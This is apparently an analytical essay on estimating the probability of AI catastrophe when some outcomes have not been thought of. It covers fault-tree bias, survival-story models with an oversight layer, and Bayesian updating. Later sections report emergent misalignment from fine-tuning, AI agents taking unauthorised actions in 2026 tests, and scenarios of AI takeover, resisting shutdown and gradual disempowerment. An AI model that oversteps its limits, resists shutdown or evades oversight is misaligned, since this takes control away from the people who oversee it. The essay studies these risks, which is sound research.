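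Moreover, people have already thought of some unseen types. An AI takeover has never happened, but it is on almost every forecaster's list. Any type that nobody has thought of must be unseen, because recorded types are known to someone. If the assumption about order held, 0.12 would therefore be an upper bound on the chance that the next incident is of a type nobody had thought of. This bound is useful, but it applies only to the next incident, which will most likely be minor, and it does not measure how harmful the new types will be.

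The methods fail for an event that happens only once. Before any observation, n is 0, and the simple rule gives θ/θ, which is 1 for every θ. This is true but uninformative, because the first thing observed is always the first of its kind. A forecaster can't use it to judge whether the outcome of the transition to advanced AI is already on their list.

She could count earlier transitions, such as the spread of farming, industrialisation and the invention of nuclear weapons, as observations. But with n = 3, the rule gives 0.25 if θ is 1 and 0.77 if θ is 10, so the answer depends mostly on the θ she chose. The transitions also happened in very different societies, and their order probably carries information.

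Schipper treats these probabilities as personal opinions, partly because, he acknowledges, people have little data on human creativity. He thinks existential-risk researchers could use such models, and mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom pictures inventions as balls drawn from an urn. For a one-time outcome, though, the model can only show how much probability the forecaster thinks she should leave for "other", and she still needs grounds for that opinion.

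### The car that won't start

Forecasters mostly rely on judgement for this figure, so it matters how well people judge what a list has left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a fault tree, a diagram in which engineers sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches, including the battery, the ignition system and vandalism, and a seventh called "all other problems".

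In the experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), some students saw the whole diagram and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Others saw a version with only three of the six named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Students given the short version should have put the omitted causes under "all other problems".

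One short version of the diagram left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students who saw the full diagram gave these three branches a total probability of 0.39 and gave "other" 0.078, so students who saw the short version should have given "other" 0.468. They gave it only twice as much as the students who saw the full diagram.

| Causes | Whole diagram | Short diagram, if consistent with it | Short diagram, as judged |
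|---|---|---|---|
| The three named branches in both versions | 0.53 | 0.53 | about 0.84 |
| The three branches that only the whole diagram named | 0.39 | (inside "other") | (inside "other") |
| All other problems | 0.08 | 0.47 | about 0.16 |

When causes were left out of the diagram, people moved only about a fifth of those causes' probability to "other" and gave the rest to the named branches. The same thing happened in a second study, where people who saw a short diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly as the students.

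Later researchers have studied how expertise affects this error, which they call pruning bias. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a slightly more encouraging result than the one for the mechanics: people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust enough.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations for why people give "other" a small probability when a fault tree leaves out causes. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), stretch a vaguely worded branch to cover them (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the diagram included the most important causes (credibility). Credibility would be a sensible reason for a small "other" if an experienced engineer had drawn the diagram, but a poor one in AI forecasting, where nobody has enough experience to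 know which outcomes are important.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about unconceived possibilities. The omitted causes were ordinary ones, such as a bad ignition, which most drivers would recognise. People who forget to allow for these seem unlikely to do better with outcomes nobody has described, but the experiment didn't test that. The 0.468 is also another group's estimate, not the real frequency of such failures. The results show that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but the whole diagram may have led people to give the named branches too much probability.

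Slovic and colleagues also describe research that compares judgements with the truth, and it suggests that people leave too little room for outcomes they haven't thought of. When people chose a range that they were 98 per cent sure contained some quantity, the true value fell outside it 20 to 50 per cent of the time, not 2 per cent. Seven well-known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would collapse its clay foundation, each giving a range that should have had a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges did. These people misjudged quantities they had thought of, so their errors are only indirect evidence about missing outcomes.

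A closer parallel to AI is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a core melt in a nuclear reactor. The committee that reviewed it wrote, "we are certain that the error bands are understated", but said it couldn't tell by how much. The committee's reasons included too little data and poor statistics.

### Why splitting an entry makes it look bigger

Fischhoff and colleagues also split one branch into two, and people then gave its causes a larger total probability. Adding detail within the branches had little effect.

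In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain results of this kind. On their account, people judge the probability of a description, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Brenner and Koehler give the example of "Joe will fly to Miami this year", which should seem less probable than "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure". They suggest that the longer description may bring to mind possibilities people had neglected, or may make familiar ones more vivid.

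These reasons have opposite implications for a forecaster. Her higher total is an improvement if naming a route to catastrophe reminded her of something she had left out, but a mistake if it only made a route she had already counted more vivid. The experiments find an increase, but she can't use them to determine which reason explains hers.

Slovic and colleagues suggest that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. Their example is the early debate over recombinant DNA, the technique for combining genes from different organisms. Scientists publicly raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms would escape and cause contamination. At first people praised the scientists for acting responsibly, but the discussion moved to increasingly frightening scenarios, and people often forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

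In "Judged Frequency of Lethal Events" (Lichtenstein et al., 1978), people judged homicide about as common as death from stroke, which actually killed about 11 times as many. They tended to overestimate dramatic causes and underestimate those that kill one person at a time. An AI forecaster may similarly find a machine rebellion easy to imagine and overlook a slow handover of decisions to AI systems.

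### Short lists and long lists

The psychological evidence implies different corrections for different lists. On a short list, "other" is probably too small. The forecaster named three outcomes and gave "other" 0.10. In the car experiment, the consistent figure for "other" was about three times the one people gave, which would raise hers to 0.30. Nobody has shown that the same factor applies to AI, so 0.30 is a reason for her to reconsider, not a corrected estimate. People who saw fewer reasons for a car to fail also gave too low a total for failure, so her total for catastrophe may be too low if she has listed few routes to it.

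A long list tends to err in the other direction, especially when it divides one kind of outcome more finely than the other. Suppose a forecaster puts her overall credence in an AI catastrophe at 0.20. She then lists 12 routes to catastrophe, gives each 0.03, and gets a total of 0.36. If she has a single entry for everything going well, some of the increase may come from the bias that Yudkowsky warned his traders about. She could check this by dividing the good outcomes just as finely and seeing whether the total for catastrophe falls back toward 0.20.

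She can also make both estimates and compare them. The gap between 0.20 and 0.36 shows how much her answer depends on the form of the question. To decide which figure is better, she has to check which routes she had in mind when she said 0.20. If she had thought of all 12, she should keep 0.20 and divide it among them. If she had never thought of four of them, she has some reason to raise her estimate, though how far is disputed.

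A long list doesn't make the probability given to its catch-all reliable either. The people who saw the whole car diagram gave "other" 0.078, and nobody asked whether they would have given it more after hearing about causes the diagram had left out. A forecasting group could test itself by hiding some known AI outcomes from half its members, asking everyone for credences, and measuring how much of the hidden outcomes' probability those members assign to "other". If they assign only a fifth of it, as the students did, the group has no reason to trust the figure it gives "other" when nothing is hidden.

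## Whether finding a new route to AI catastrophe raises its total probability

The forecaster's credence in catastrophe was 0.20 before her colleague described gradual loss of control. Whether this new route raises her credence depends on how she reached that number. Some people add up the routes to catastrophe they can think of, so their total rises whenever they think of another, while others list ways humanity could survive, so their probability of catastrophe falls whenever they think of another way to survive.

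### A model built from ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways to survive. They begin with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails. They describe four "survival stories" in which one of them does:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
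- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The model covers the next few thousand years. "Destroying humanity" includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their personal lives.

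Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of safety. They borrow the "Swiss cheese" picture from accident research, in which a disaster happens only if there is a hole in every slice. They also compare the situation to tossing up to four biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives, and if it lands tails, humanity tosses the next one. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. With T, C, A and O for the four stories in the order above:

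P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails, given that T fails) × P(A fails, given that T and C fail) × P(O fails, given that T, C and A fail)

The stories don't have to be independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier stories having failed. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability and the assumption that humanity is destroyed if and only if all four stories fail. If each story has a 0.5 chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the probability that humanity is destroyed is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. Other inputs give very different results.

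| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| "Alignment fan" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.479 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.656 |

Disagreements about single layers compound. The strong optimist gives each story nine times the pessimist's chance of success, and the pessimist's figure for doom is 6,561 times the optimist's. Someone who puts every story's chance between 0.05 and 0.25 gets a figure for doom between about 0.32 and 0.81. (The paper prints 24 per cent for the lower end, which looks like a slip, since 0.75 to the fourth power is about 0.32.)

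Cappelen and colleagues still think the probability of doom is at least about 5 per cent. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity. To keep the probability of doom under 5 per cent, you must then be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight will work if both plateaus fail. They think the difficulties they raise for each story make that much confidence hard to defend.

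"AI Survival Stories" deliberately leaves out how AI systems would destroy humanity, whether by weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment. A newly discovered method therefore adds no factor to the paper's formula. It can change the result only by making one of the four survival stories less likely to succeed.

### Other survival stories

The four survival stories may not be the only ones, as Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge near the end of the paper. They suggest adding an option for "other survival stories" and leave the calculation "as an exercise for the reader". They see no obvious reason why the addition would vindicate the strong optimist.

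The claim about the strong optimist is right. To bring the moderate optimist's probability of catastrophe down from 6.25 per cent to the strong optimist's 0.01 per cent, the unlisted stories would need a 99.84 per cent chance of saving humanity after all four listed ones had failed. But they would need a chance of only just over 20 per cent to bring it below the 5 per cent threshold.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) gives a catch-all layer a 50 per cent chance of success because he has no reason to favour success or failure. This halves the probability of doom to 3.125 per cent. He then supposes that we discover four equally possible survival stories inside the catch-all. He gives each of them 50 per cent for the same reason, and the probability of doom falls to 0.39 per cent. He concludes that nobody has a sensible basis for assigning the catch-all a probability or even a range, and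 probably none for assigning one to doom, except conditionally on the catch-all.

The fall from 6.25 to 3.125 per cent corrects an omission, because the four-layer figure gave unlisted stories no chance of success. The fall from 3.125 to 0.39 per cent happens because Grossi gives each of the four stories in the catch-all a 0.5 chance of success, which raises the catch-all's own chance from 0.5 to about 0.94. The catch-all fails only if every story inside it fails, and he had already given that a probability of 0.5. Finding that it contains four stories doesn't change that probability. If each story has about a 0.16 chance of success, the chance that all four fail is still 0.5 and doom stays at 3.125 per cent.

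The four stories only split the catch-all, so this is a refinement, and under reverse Bayesianism the catch-all's total probability would stay at 0.5. Steele and Stefánsson would allow a change if the discovery gave a reason for one. Finding four survival stories might give someone who had doubted that there were any more a reason to raise the 0.5. How far she should raise it would depend on how plausible the four are, which Grossi's calculation leaves out.

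Grossi shows that the same method can also raise the figure. He argues that the best way to oversee powerful AI will probably use other, aligned AI, so he splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and divides oversight's 0.5 chance of success equally between them. If alignment has failed, the first kind is unavailable, so oversight has only a 0.25 chance of success and the probability of doom rises to 9.375 per cent. Adding a third kind of oversight, which works by banning powerful AI, raises it to about 10.4 per cent.

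| How the person divides the question before applying 50:50 | Doom |
|---|---|
| Doom or no doom | 50% |
| Four layers | 6.25% |
| Four layers, with oversight split in two | 9.375% |
| Four layers, with oversight split in three | 10.4% |
| Four layers and a catch-all | 3.125% |
| Four layers and a catch-all split into four | 0.39% |

The top row is an addition to Grossi's figures. The probability of doom changes from row to row even though no one has learned anything new about AI. That is a good reason to distrust 50:50 guesses, but it doesn't show that every figure for doom is baseless, because a forecaster can have reasons for her probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues, for instance, defined oversight's chance of success as its chance once alignment has failed. Someone who settled on 0.5 after thinking about that case has already considered that aligned AI would be unavailable, so she has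 no reason to halve her figure on that account.

Grossi's other arguments don't rely on 50:50 guesses. He points out that people often fail to foresee what a technology will do. Engineers built the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones. He adds that unlisted stories might interact with the listed ones in unknown ways. These are good reasons not to set a precise figure for the catch-all, but we can still give a range, because on this model humanity can't be destroyed unless all four listed stories fail. Anyone who accepts 6.25 per cent as the chance of that must put the probability of doom between 0 and 6.25 per cent, whatever the catch-all contains.

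### Upper and lower bounds

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, another commentary on the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the probability of doom, since the list may leave some out. A list of "destruction stories" gives a lower bound for the same reason. He recommends using both.

Dung's example of a missing story is a "multipolar" future with many superhuman AI systems. Some are beyond anyone's control, but the others would stop any one of them from destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues had classed such futures as a limiting case of oversight. Dung replies that if a person didn't consider this scenario when she set her probability for oversight, her figure is too low, even if her definition of oversight covers the scenario. For the same reason, he thinks adding a story defined as "all the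 survival stories I have missed" doesn't help.

In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept multipolar futures as a fifth survival story and agree that their model gives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, but they doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

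Comparing AI catastrophe to a guest missing a party assumes what is in dispute. People know why guests miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI. Even for a familiar event like a car not starting, people who judged a short list of possible reasons gave too little probability to the reasons left off it.

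The bound also holds only if humanity survives in every survival story. In a reply to another commentator, Cappelen and colleagues mention that racing to build AI might lead the United States and China into nuclear war before anyone builds an extremely powerful system. AI development could then cause a catastrophe even if technical plateau were true. They also consider weak AI systems that drive humanity extinct over hundreds of years, and say that this wouldn't count as a technical plateau, because the systems were evidently powerful enough. That keeps the definitions consistent, but anyone who hadn't thought of slow extinction would have to lower her probability for technical plateau. If she lowered it from 0.5 to 0.4 and left her other probabilities unchanged, doom would rise from 6.25 to 7.5 per cent.

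So a new route to catastrophe can raise the total probability in this model too. Grossi describes a route that involves two of the listed layers. A frightening accident leads governments to attempt a ban, and funding for AI research dries up. Powerful AI still arrives later, mostly by improving itself, and by then methods of oversight are out of date. On his account, the attempted ban makes oversight less likely to succeed. The model doesn't represent this effect because it treats the layers as separate.

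### Why the choice of list decides the direction

Most models of AI risk list routes to catastrophe. Suppose there are four, each with an independent 10 per cent chance. The chance that none happens is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 34 per cent. A fifth such route raises it to 41 per cent. It adds less than 10 points because it matters only in the 66 per cent of cases where none of the other four happens. It would add less still if it shared a cause with them.

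| What the list contains | Total with four entries | Total with a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Routes to catastrophe, 0.1 each | 34% | 41% |
| Ways to survive, 0.5 each | 6.25% | 3.1% |

The totals move in opposite directions because the two methods count unlisted futures differently. Vredenburgh (2025) observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that debates about AI usually assume humanity will survive and ask what might destroy it, whereas Cappelen and colleagues assume destruction and ask what might prevent it. Adding up routes to catastrophe without a catch-all for unknown ones counts every unlisted future as safe, while multiplying the probabilities that each survival story fails counts every unlisted future as catastrophic.

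Suppose a person assigns a probability of 0.20 to the routes to catastrophe she can name, 0.65 to the safe outcomes she can name, and 0.15 to everything else, and thinks a third of that remaining 0.15 belongs to catastrophic outcomes. Her credence in catastrophe is 0.25, but her named routes alone give 0.20, and subtracting her named safe outcomes from 1 gives 0.35. Either of these last two figures can therefore change without a change in her credence in catastrophe.

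| | Sum of named routes | 1 minus named safe outcomes | Credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After naming a new route to catastrophe worth 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After naming a new safe outcome worth 0.04 instead | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

In both cases she has named something she had already allowed for under "everything else", so the bounds move closer together and her credence stays the same. If someone reports the summed probabilities of her named routes as her probability of catastrophe, that figure will rise with every discovery, but much of the rise only corrects for having counted everything unnamed as safe.

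Dung suggests adding up the probabilities someone assigns to her destruction stories and comparing the sum with the upper bound on the probability of destruction implied by her survival stories. If the sum is higher, at least one estimate is wrong and her credences are incoherent, which she might not notice from either list alone.

New routes also stop raising the total probability when the list of routes is complete by definition. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort all the ways AI could cause the deaths of all or almost all humans into five pathways. Four cover killing intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system, and the fifth covers killing that nobody intends. They call it tautological that survival requires preventing all five. Any newly discovered route to human extinction must therefore belong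 to one of the five. The person using the list then faces Dung's question of whether she had anything like the new route in mind when she estimated that pathway's probability.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Every AI outcome either is a catastrophe or isn't, and no discovery can add a third possibility. A forecaster can therefore always hold coherent credences in the two, such as 0.20 and 0.80, even if her list of routes to catastrophe is incomplete. She still needs grounds for choosing 0.20 over 0.02 or 0.60, and those grounds may come from the routes.

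Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think the grounds can come from elsewhere. Their online answer to the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. You can't predict its moves unless you play as well as it does, but you can easily predict that it will beat you. They argue that, similarly, a more capable AI system's actions are harder to predict, but it is easier to predict that the system will get what it is aiming for.

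They add that your belief about who will win draws on more than your guesses about individual moves. The rules of chess determine the consequences of every move, but you can't work most of them out. When a stronger player surprises you with a move, you learn something about those consequences. A player who expected from the start to lose to a chess program has little reason to become more pessimistic each time she notices another way it could checkmate her. If a forecaster's credence in AI takeover rests on this kind of argument, discovering a new method of takeover should divide that credence among more methods without raising the total.

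Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, reaches a similar view by another path. He lists three "persuasion paradoxes" that make the usual kind of argument about extremely capable AI difficult:

- If people can already describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence.
- A strong enough argument that the danger is real will probably lead people to avert it.
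- The most direct way to make the argument is to describe a concrete route, but most people sensibly hesitate to work out or publish one.

If he is right, published lists leave out many of the most dangerous routes, and the sum of their probabilities is too low even if each one is accurate. He also accepts that people may reasonably ask for details. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials would undergo fission and why this could cause an explosion.

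Describing a route to catastrophe can make it less probable, because the warning may lead people to prevent it. Critch and Tsimerman publish their scenarios partly to win support for prevention. Suppose a forecaster would give gradual loss of control a probability of 0.10 if nobody acted to prevent it, but she expects a colleague's warning to persuade some governments to keep the power to reverse their decisions. She might then lower the probability to 0.06. The reduction depends on how she expects people to respond, so it would not apply to every newly discovered route.

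### Whether the total still comes from listed routes

The chess comparison is convincing because we know that Stockfish has repeatedly beaten human players, that the rules give it an aim that conflicts with yours, and that both sides start with equal pieces. A program that began with only a king and a few pawns could lose to a good amateur. No comparable record exists for superhuman AI, so a forecaster must estimate how large its advantage will be, whether its aims will conflict with ours, and what resources it will start with.

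Yudkowsky and Soares's answer concerns only whether an AI system will reach its goal. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on the goal, and expecting bad goals requires a separate argument. Cappelen and colleagues give some general reasons, such as competition for scarce resources and the likelihood that AI systems will resist human control. These reasons don't describe a route step by step, so they give some support for expecting a takeover that doesn't depend on a list of methods.

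The prediction that a stronger player will win supports a forecast of takeover, which was already on the forecaster's list. It doesn't cover gradual loss of control, in which no AI system plays against humanity. So it can't be her reason for keeping her total probability of catastrophe at 0.20 when she adds gradual loss of control to the list.

Surveys might provide a total that doesn't come from a list of routes, because they can ask respondents directly how probable human extinction from AI is. Cappelen and colleagues note that their estimates fit surveys of AI researchers. But the respondents may have based their answers on the routes they knew. A researcher could test this by asking one group for the total without any reading and another group after it had read about an unfamiliar route. If the second group gave a higher total, this would suggest that the first group's figure depended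 on a list, although some of the difference could come from the vividness of the description.

### Three totals for the same discovery

In the running example, the forecaster gives gradual loss of control a credence of 0.10. Her new total probability of catastrophe depends on which other credences she lowers to make room for it.

| Where the 0.10 comes from | Stagnation | Managed transition | AI takeover | Gradual loss of control | Catastrophe |
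|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (in effect, takeover) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Every old outcome in proportion | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Managed transition | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

All three rows are coherent. The total equals 0.30 minus any reduction in the probability of takeover, so the dispute is about how much probability she should move from takeover to the new route.

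Her probability for catastrophe should stay at 0.20 if her grounds for that figure didn't depend on the route. She might have reasoned that a species rarely stays in charge once something more capable exists, however the change comes about, and written "takeover" only because she knew of no other route. Catastrophe is then like tails on Mahtani's fair coin, which keeps its probability when someone learns that the tails side can show a second picture. Her probability for takeover should fall to 0.10, because the earlier figure covered every route.

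She should move to 0.28 if she judged the three outcomes separately and the discovery gives her equal reason to doubt each one, as reverse Bayesianism assumes. The second condition is doubtful, because the discovery gives her little evidence about stagnation.

She should raise her probability of catastrophe to 0.30 if some of the futures she had counted as managed transitions now look like gradual loss of control, and her reasons for expecting a takeover are just as strong as before. The probability of "catastrophe" then rises in the same way as that of "a tenant" in Mahtani's flat example, which goes up when you think of a second tenant.

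The forecaster's case is closest to the last of these, because her 0.20 for catastrophe covered only takeover, and gradual loss of control looks most like a managed transition. Most of its 0.10 should therefore come from managed transition, and her total should be close to 0.30. If she had been unsure how she reached her original figure, she could have taken a weighted average of the totals in the three rows. With half of the weight on the bottom row and a quarter on each of the others, her total would be 0.27.

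The answer also depends on how "catastrophe" is defined. She agreed with her colleague that gradual loss of control would be a catastrophe. Under Cappelen and colleagues' definition, it might not be one if people lost political control but could still live as they chose. In that case, taking the 0.10 from every outcome in proportion to its probability would lower her credence in catastrophe to 0.18, because the new outcome would take some probability from takeover without counting as a catastrophe itself.

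If someone expects further conversations to turn up more routes to AI catastrophe, Pettigrew's Weak Reflection Principle gives them a reason to raise their total probability of catastrophe now. They can do this by adding an "other" entry to their list of outcomes and counting part of its probability as catastrophic.

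## Whether surprises in AI have been unconceived or only underrated

How much credence "other" should get depends partly on how often AI has surprised people with something nobody had thought of. Surprise alone doesn't show that nobody had, because people also find it surprising when something they had considered and dismissed comes true. One way to tell the difference is to look for descriptions in print from before the event. The search can turn out in three ways:

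- **Unconceived.** Nobody had described the possibility, so learning of it was awareness growth.
- **Conceived only in coarse terms.** Someone had written, for example, that AI systems might pick up bad habits in training. Learning which habit, and how, was also awareness growth, but of the kind that splits an old entry.
- **Described in detail and given little weight.** The possibility was already on somebody's list, so the event calls only for ordinary updating.

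A broad warning seems to fit almost any event after it has happened. A useful check is to ask whether someone who had bet on the old description would clearly have won. This test is better at showing that an outcome had been thought of than that it hadn't, since a search can find an earlier description but can't prove that none exists. It also counts an outcome as thought of if anyone had thought of it, even if a particular forecaster had not.

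### Surprises that call only for ordinary updating

A forecaster who is coherent over time can expect only limited surprise from a possibility she has already thought of. If she will change her mind only by conditionalisation, her credence today must be a weighted average of the credences she might hold later, as under the Weak Reflection Principle. Suppose she gives an event 0.02. The chance that her credence will ever reach 0.20 is at most 1 in 10, because a larger chance would push the average above 0.02 even if her credence fell to 0 in every other case. In general, the chance that a credence will ever grow to x times its present value is at most 1/x.

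She may still be able to predict the direction of the change. Suppose she is 0.8 confident that the next generation of AI systems will do months of skilled work unaided. She puts catastrophe at 0.30 if they can and 0.05 if they can't, so her credence in catastrophe today must be 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.25. She should think it will probably rise, since there is an 80 per cent chance that it will go up by 0.05. The expected change is still zero, because there is a 20 per cent chance that it will go down by 0.20.

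If she says 0.10 for catastrophe in general while still holding the other three figures, she is incoherent today. A subtler mistake is to get the conditional figure wrong. She might say 0.12 for a system she can only imagine, then 0.30 once she is using it, although it does exactly what she expected. She has learned nothing that justifies the change, so at least one of the two figures was wrong. The mistake may be in the later one, because a vivid danger can seem more probable than it is. She could have looked for the conflict earlier by asking how worried she would be with the system in front of her.

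The 1/x limit assumes a fixed list of outcomes, so someone whose credence has risen tenfold has an excuse if she had never thought of the event. Her excuse is weaker if she had read a detailed description of it years before. One such rise doesn't prove she made a mistake, since things with a 10 per cent chance do happen. A rise from 0.001 to 0.1 is harder to excuse, because she should have given a rise that large a chance of at most 1 in 100.

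### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw can make a model misbehave in many areas the data did not cover. They called this emergent misalignment.

Six years earlier, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had given a general warning in *What failure looks like* (2019) that training might produce systems that seek influence. They would score well in training because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. He was writing about unintended goals and didn't suggest that a small flaw in the data would spread to unrelated behaviour, so Betley and colleagues' result would not have won a bet on his description. On this evidence, emergent misalignment belongs in the second group, although a wider search might find a closer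 match.

Asking researchers to guess the result of such an experiment before they see it can show whether they underrated the result, but not whether they would have thought of it unprompted, because the question itself describes the possibility.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran a test of this kind with AI systems as the forecasters. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery. In one test question, a user asks whether putting all his savings into high-risk investments is a bold, smart move, and the misaligned answer congratulates him. The forecaster sees a sample of the training data and a definition of the misbehaviour, then gives a probability that fine-tuning will significantly increase the misbehaviour, by more than harmless training would.

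Misbehaviour rose in about 22 per cent of the test cases, which used the five most capable models and new datasets. Chen and colleagues also scored forecasters on a version with equal numbers of rises and non-rises, where guessing gets 50 per cent right. GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8 per cent, Fable 5 got 51.0, and a more structured method got 69.7. In the structured method, one AI system reads the data and rates how strongly and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour had emerged in weaker models and how prone the target model already was to it. The method's average squared error was 0.134, a modest improvement on the roughly 0.17 that always answering 0.22 would have scored.

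These forecasters were told of the possibility explicitly and, without help, still did little better than chance. Listing an outcome may therefore give a forecaster little idea of its probability.

Later experiments have also made it less clear what the discovery was. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. The researchers then found that the lengths of the responses in their data explained most of the effect. After evening out the lengths, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless statements of preference. After training on aesthetic preferences, 5.9 per cent of a model's coherent answers counted as misaligned (54 of 918), and after training on scatological ones, 4.5 per cent did (47 of 1,039). Other researchers had reported 4.0 per cent for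 training on deliberately misaligned code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that these rates also depend on the AI judge, the cut-off and the questions, and that two models with similar rates can have changed in quite different ways.

If harmless data can produce the same effect, a better description of the discovery might be "fine-tuning has side effects that are hard to predict". An earlier writer is much more likely to have said that. So whether anyone had conceived of emergent misalignment depends on how we describe it.

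### Gradual disempowerment

Researchers have also written about the outcome the forecaster's colleague described. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and thought. People also steer these systems on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. As AI systems replace people, both kinds of influence weaken. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and companies that grow rich on AI can use their money to shape policy and opinion. In the end people can't command resources or influence events, and may not survive, even if no AI system plots against them.

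Christiano had told a similar story in the first part of his 2019 essay. In it, machine learning makes it easier to pursue what people can measure, such as reported crime, than what they want, such as less crime. Institutions drift towards the measurable stand-ins until people can no longer correct them.

| | Christiano (2019) | Kulveit and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Why institutions stop serving people | AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want | Institutions no longer need people's work and thought |
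| Why holding back fails | States that hold back fall behind economically and militarily | Competitors who hand more to AI displace those who resist |
| Why people may not stop it | There may be no clear point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong | Pressure in one system spreads to the others, and growth can hide the loss of influence |
| Whether obedient AI would prevent it | He presents it as a result of failing to make AI systems try to do what people want | Each system can follow its instructions while people lose control |

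Descriptions of the gradual outcome had therefore been published in some detail by 2019, and Christiano wrote that none of his concerns was novel. Ord mentioned it in 2020. Even so, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes them as a new class and cites Ord among the writers who expect a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues think the debate had concentrated on deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover, which suggests that people had underrated the gradual outcome.

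When the two texts are compared, only the last row of the table looks new. Someone who had read only Christiano might have counted every future with obedient AI systems as safe, and Kulveit and colleagues give her a reason not to. This is a refinement for her, because it adds a new route to an outcome already on her list, but the whole outcome was an expansion for the forecaster, who had read neither text. Published lists soon included the outcome. By August 2025, seven months after Kulveit and colleagues' paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) had an entry for gradual loss of control.

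### Agents that overstepped their limits in tests

In 2026 AI developers reported that some of their AI agents had taken actions during tests that nobody had authorised.

Writers had described the main elements before then. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI systems can act outside the contexts people set for them, and warns that safety measures that work in testing may fail in deployment. Christiano imagined automated systems that seize resources and resist being shut down.

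But a bet on any one of these descriptions would have been hard to settle. The systems Christiano described seek influence, but an agent can overstep its limits in a test without seeking any. Wisakanto and colleagues warned of safeguards that hold in testing and fail afterwards, but these agents overstepped their limits during testing. I would put the individual elements in the third group and their combination in the second.

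It is harder to show that people had underrated the combination. A precise scenario deserves a low probability even when the general danger is high. As Christiano wrote, "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." To show that forecasters underrated the general danger, we would need the probabilities they gave it before 2026, and the earlier descriptions of similar hazards by Christiano and by Wisakanto and colleagues don't include any.

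### How institutions look for what is missing

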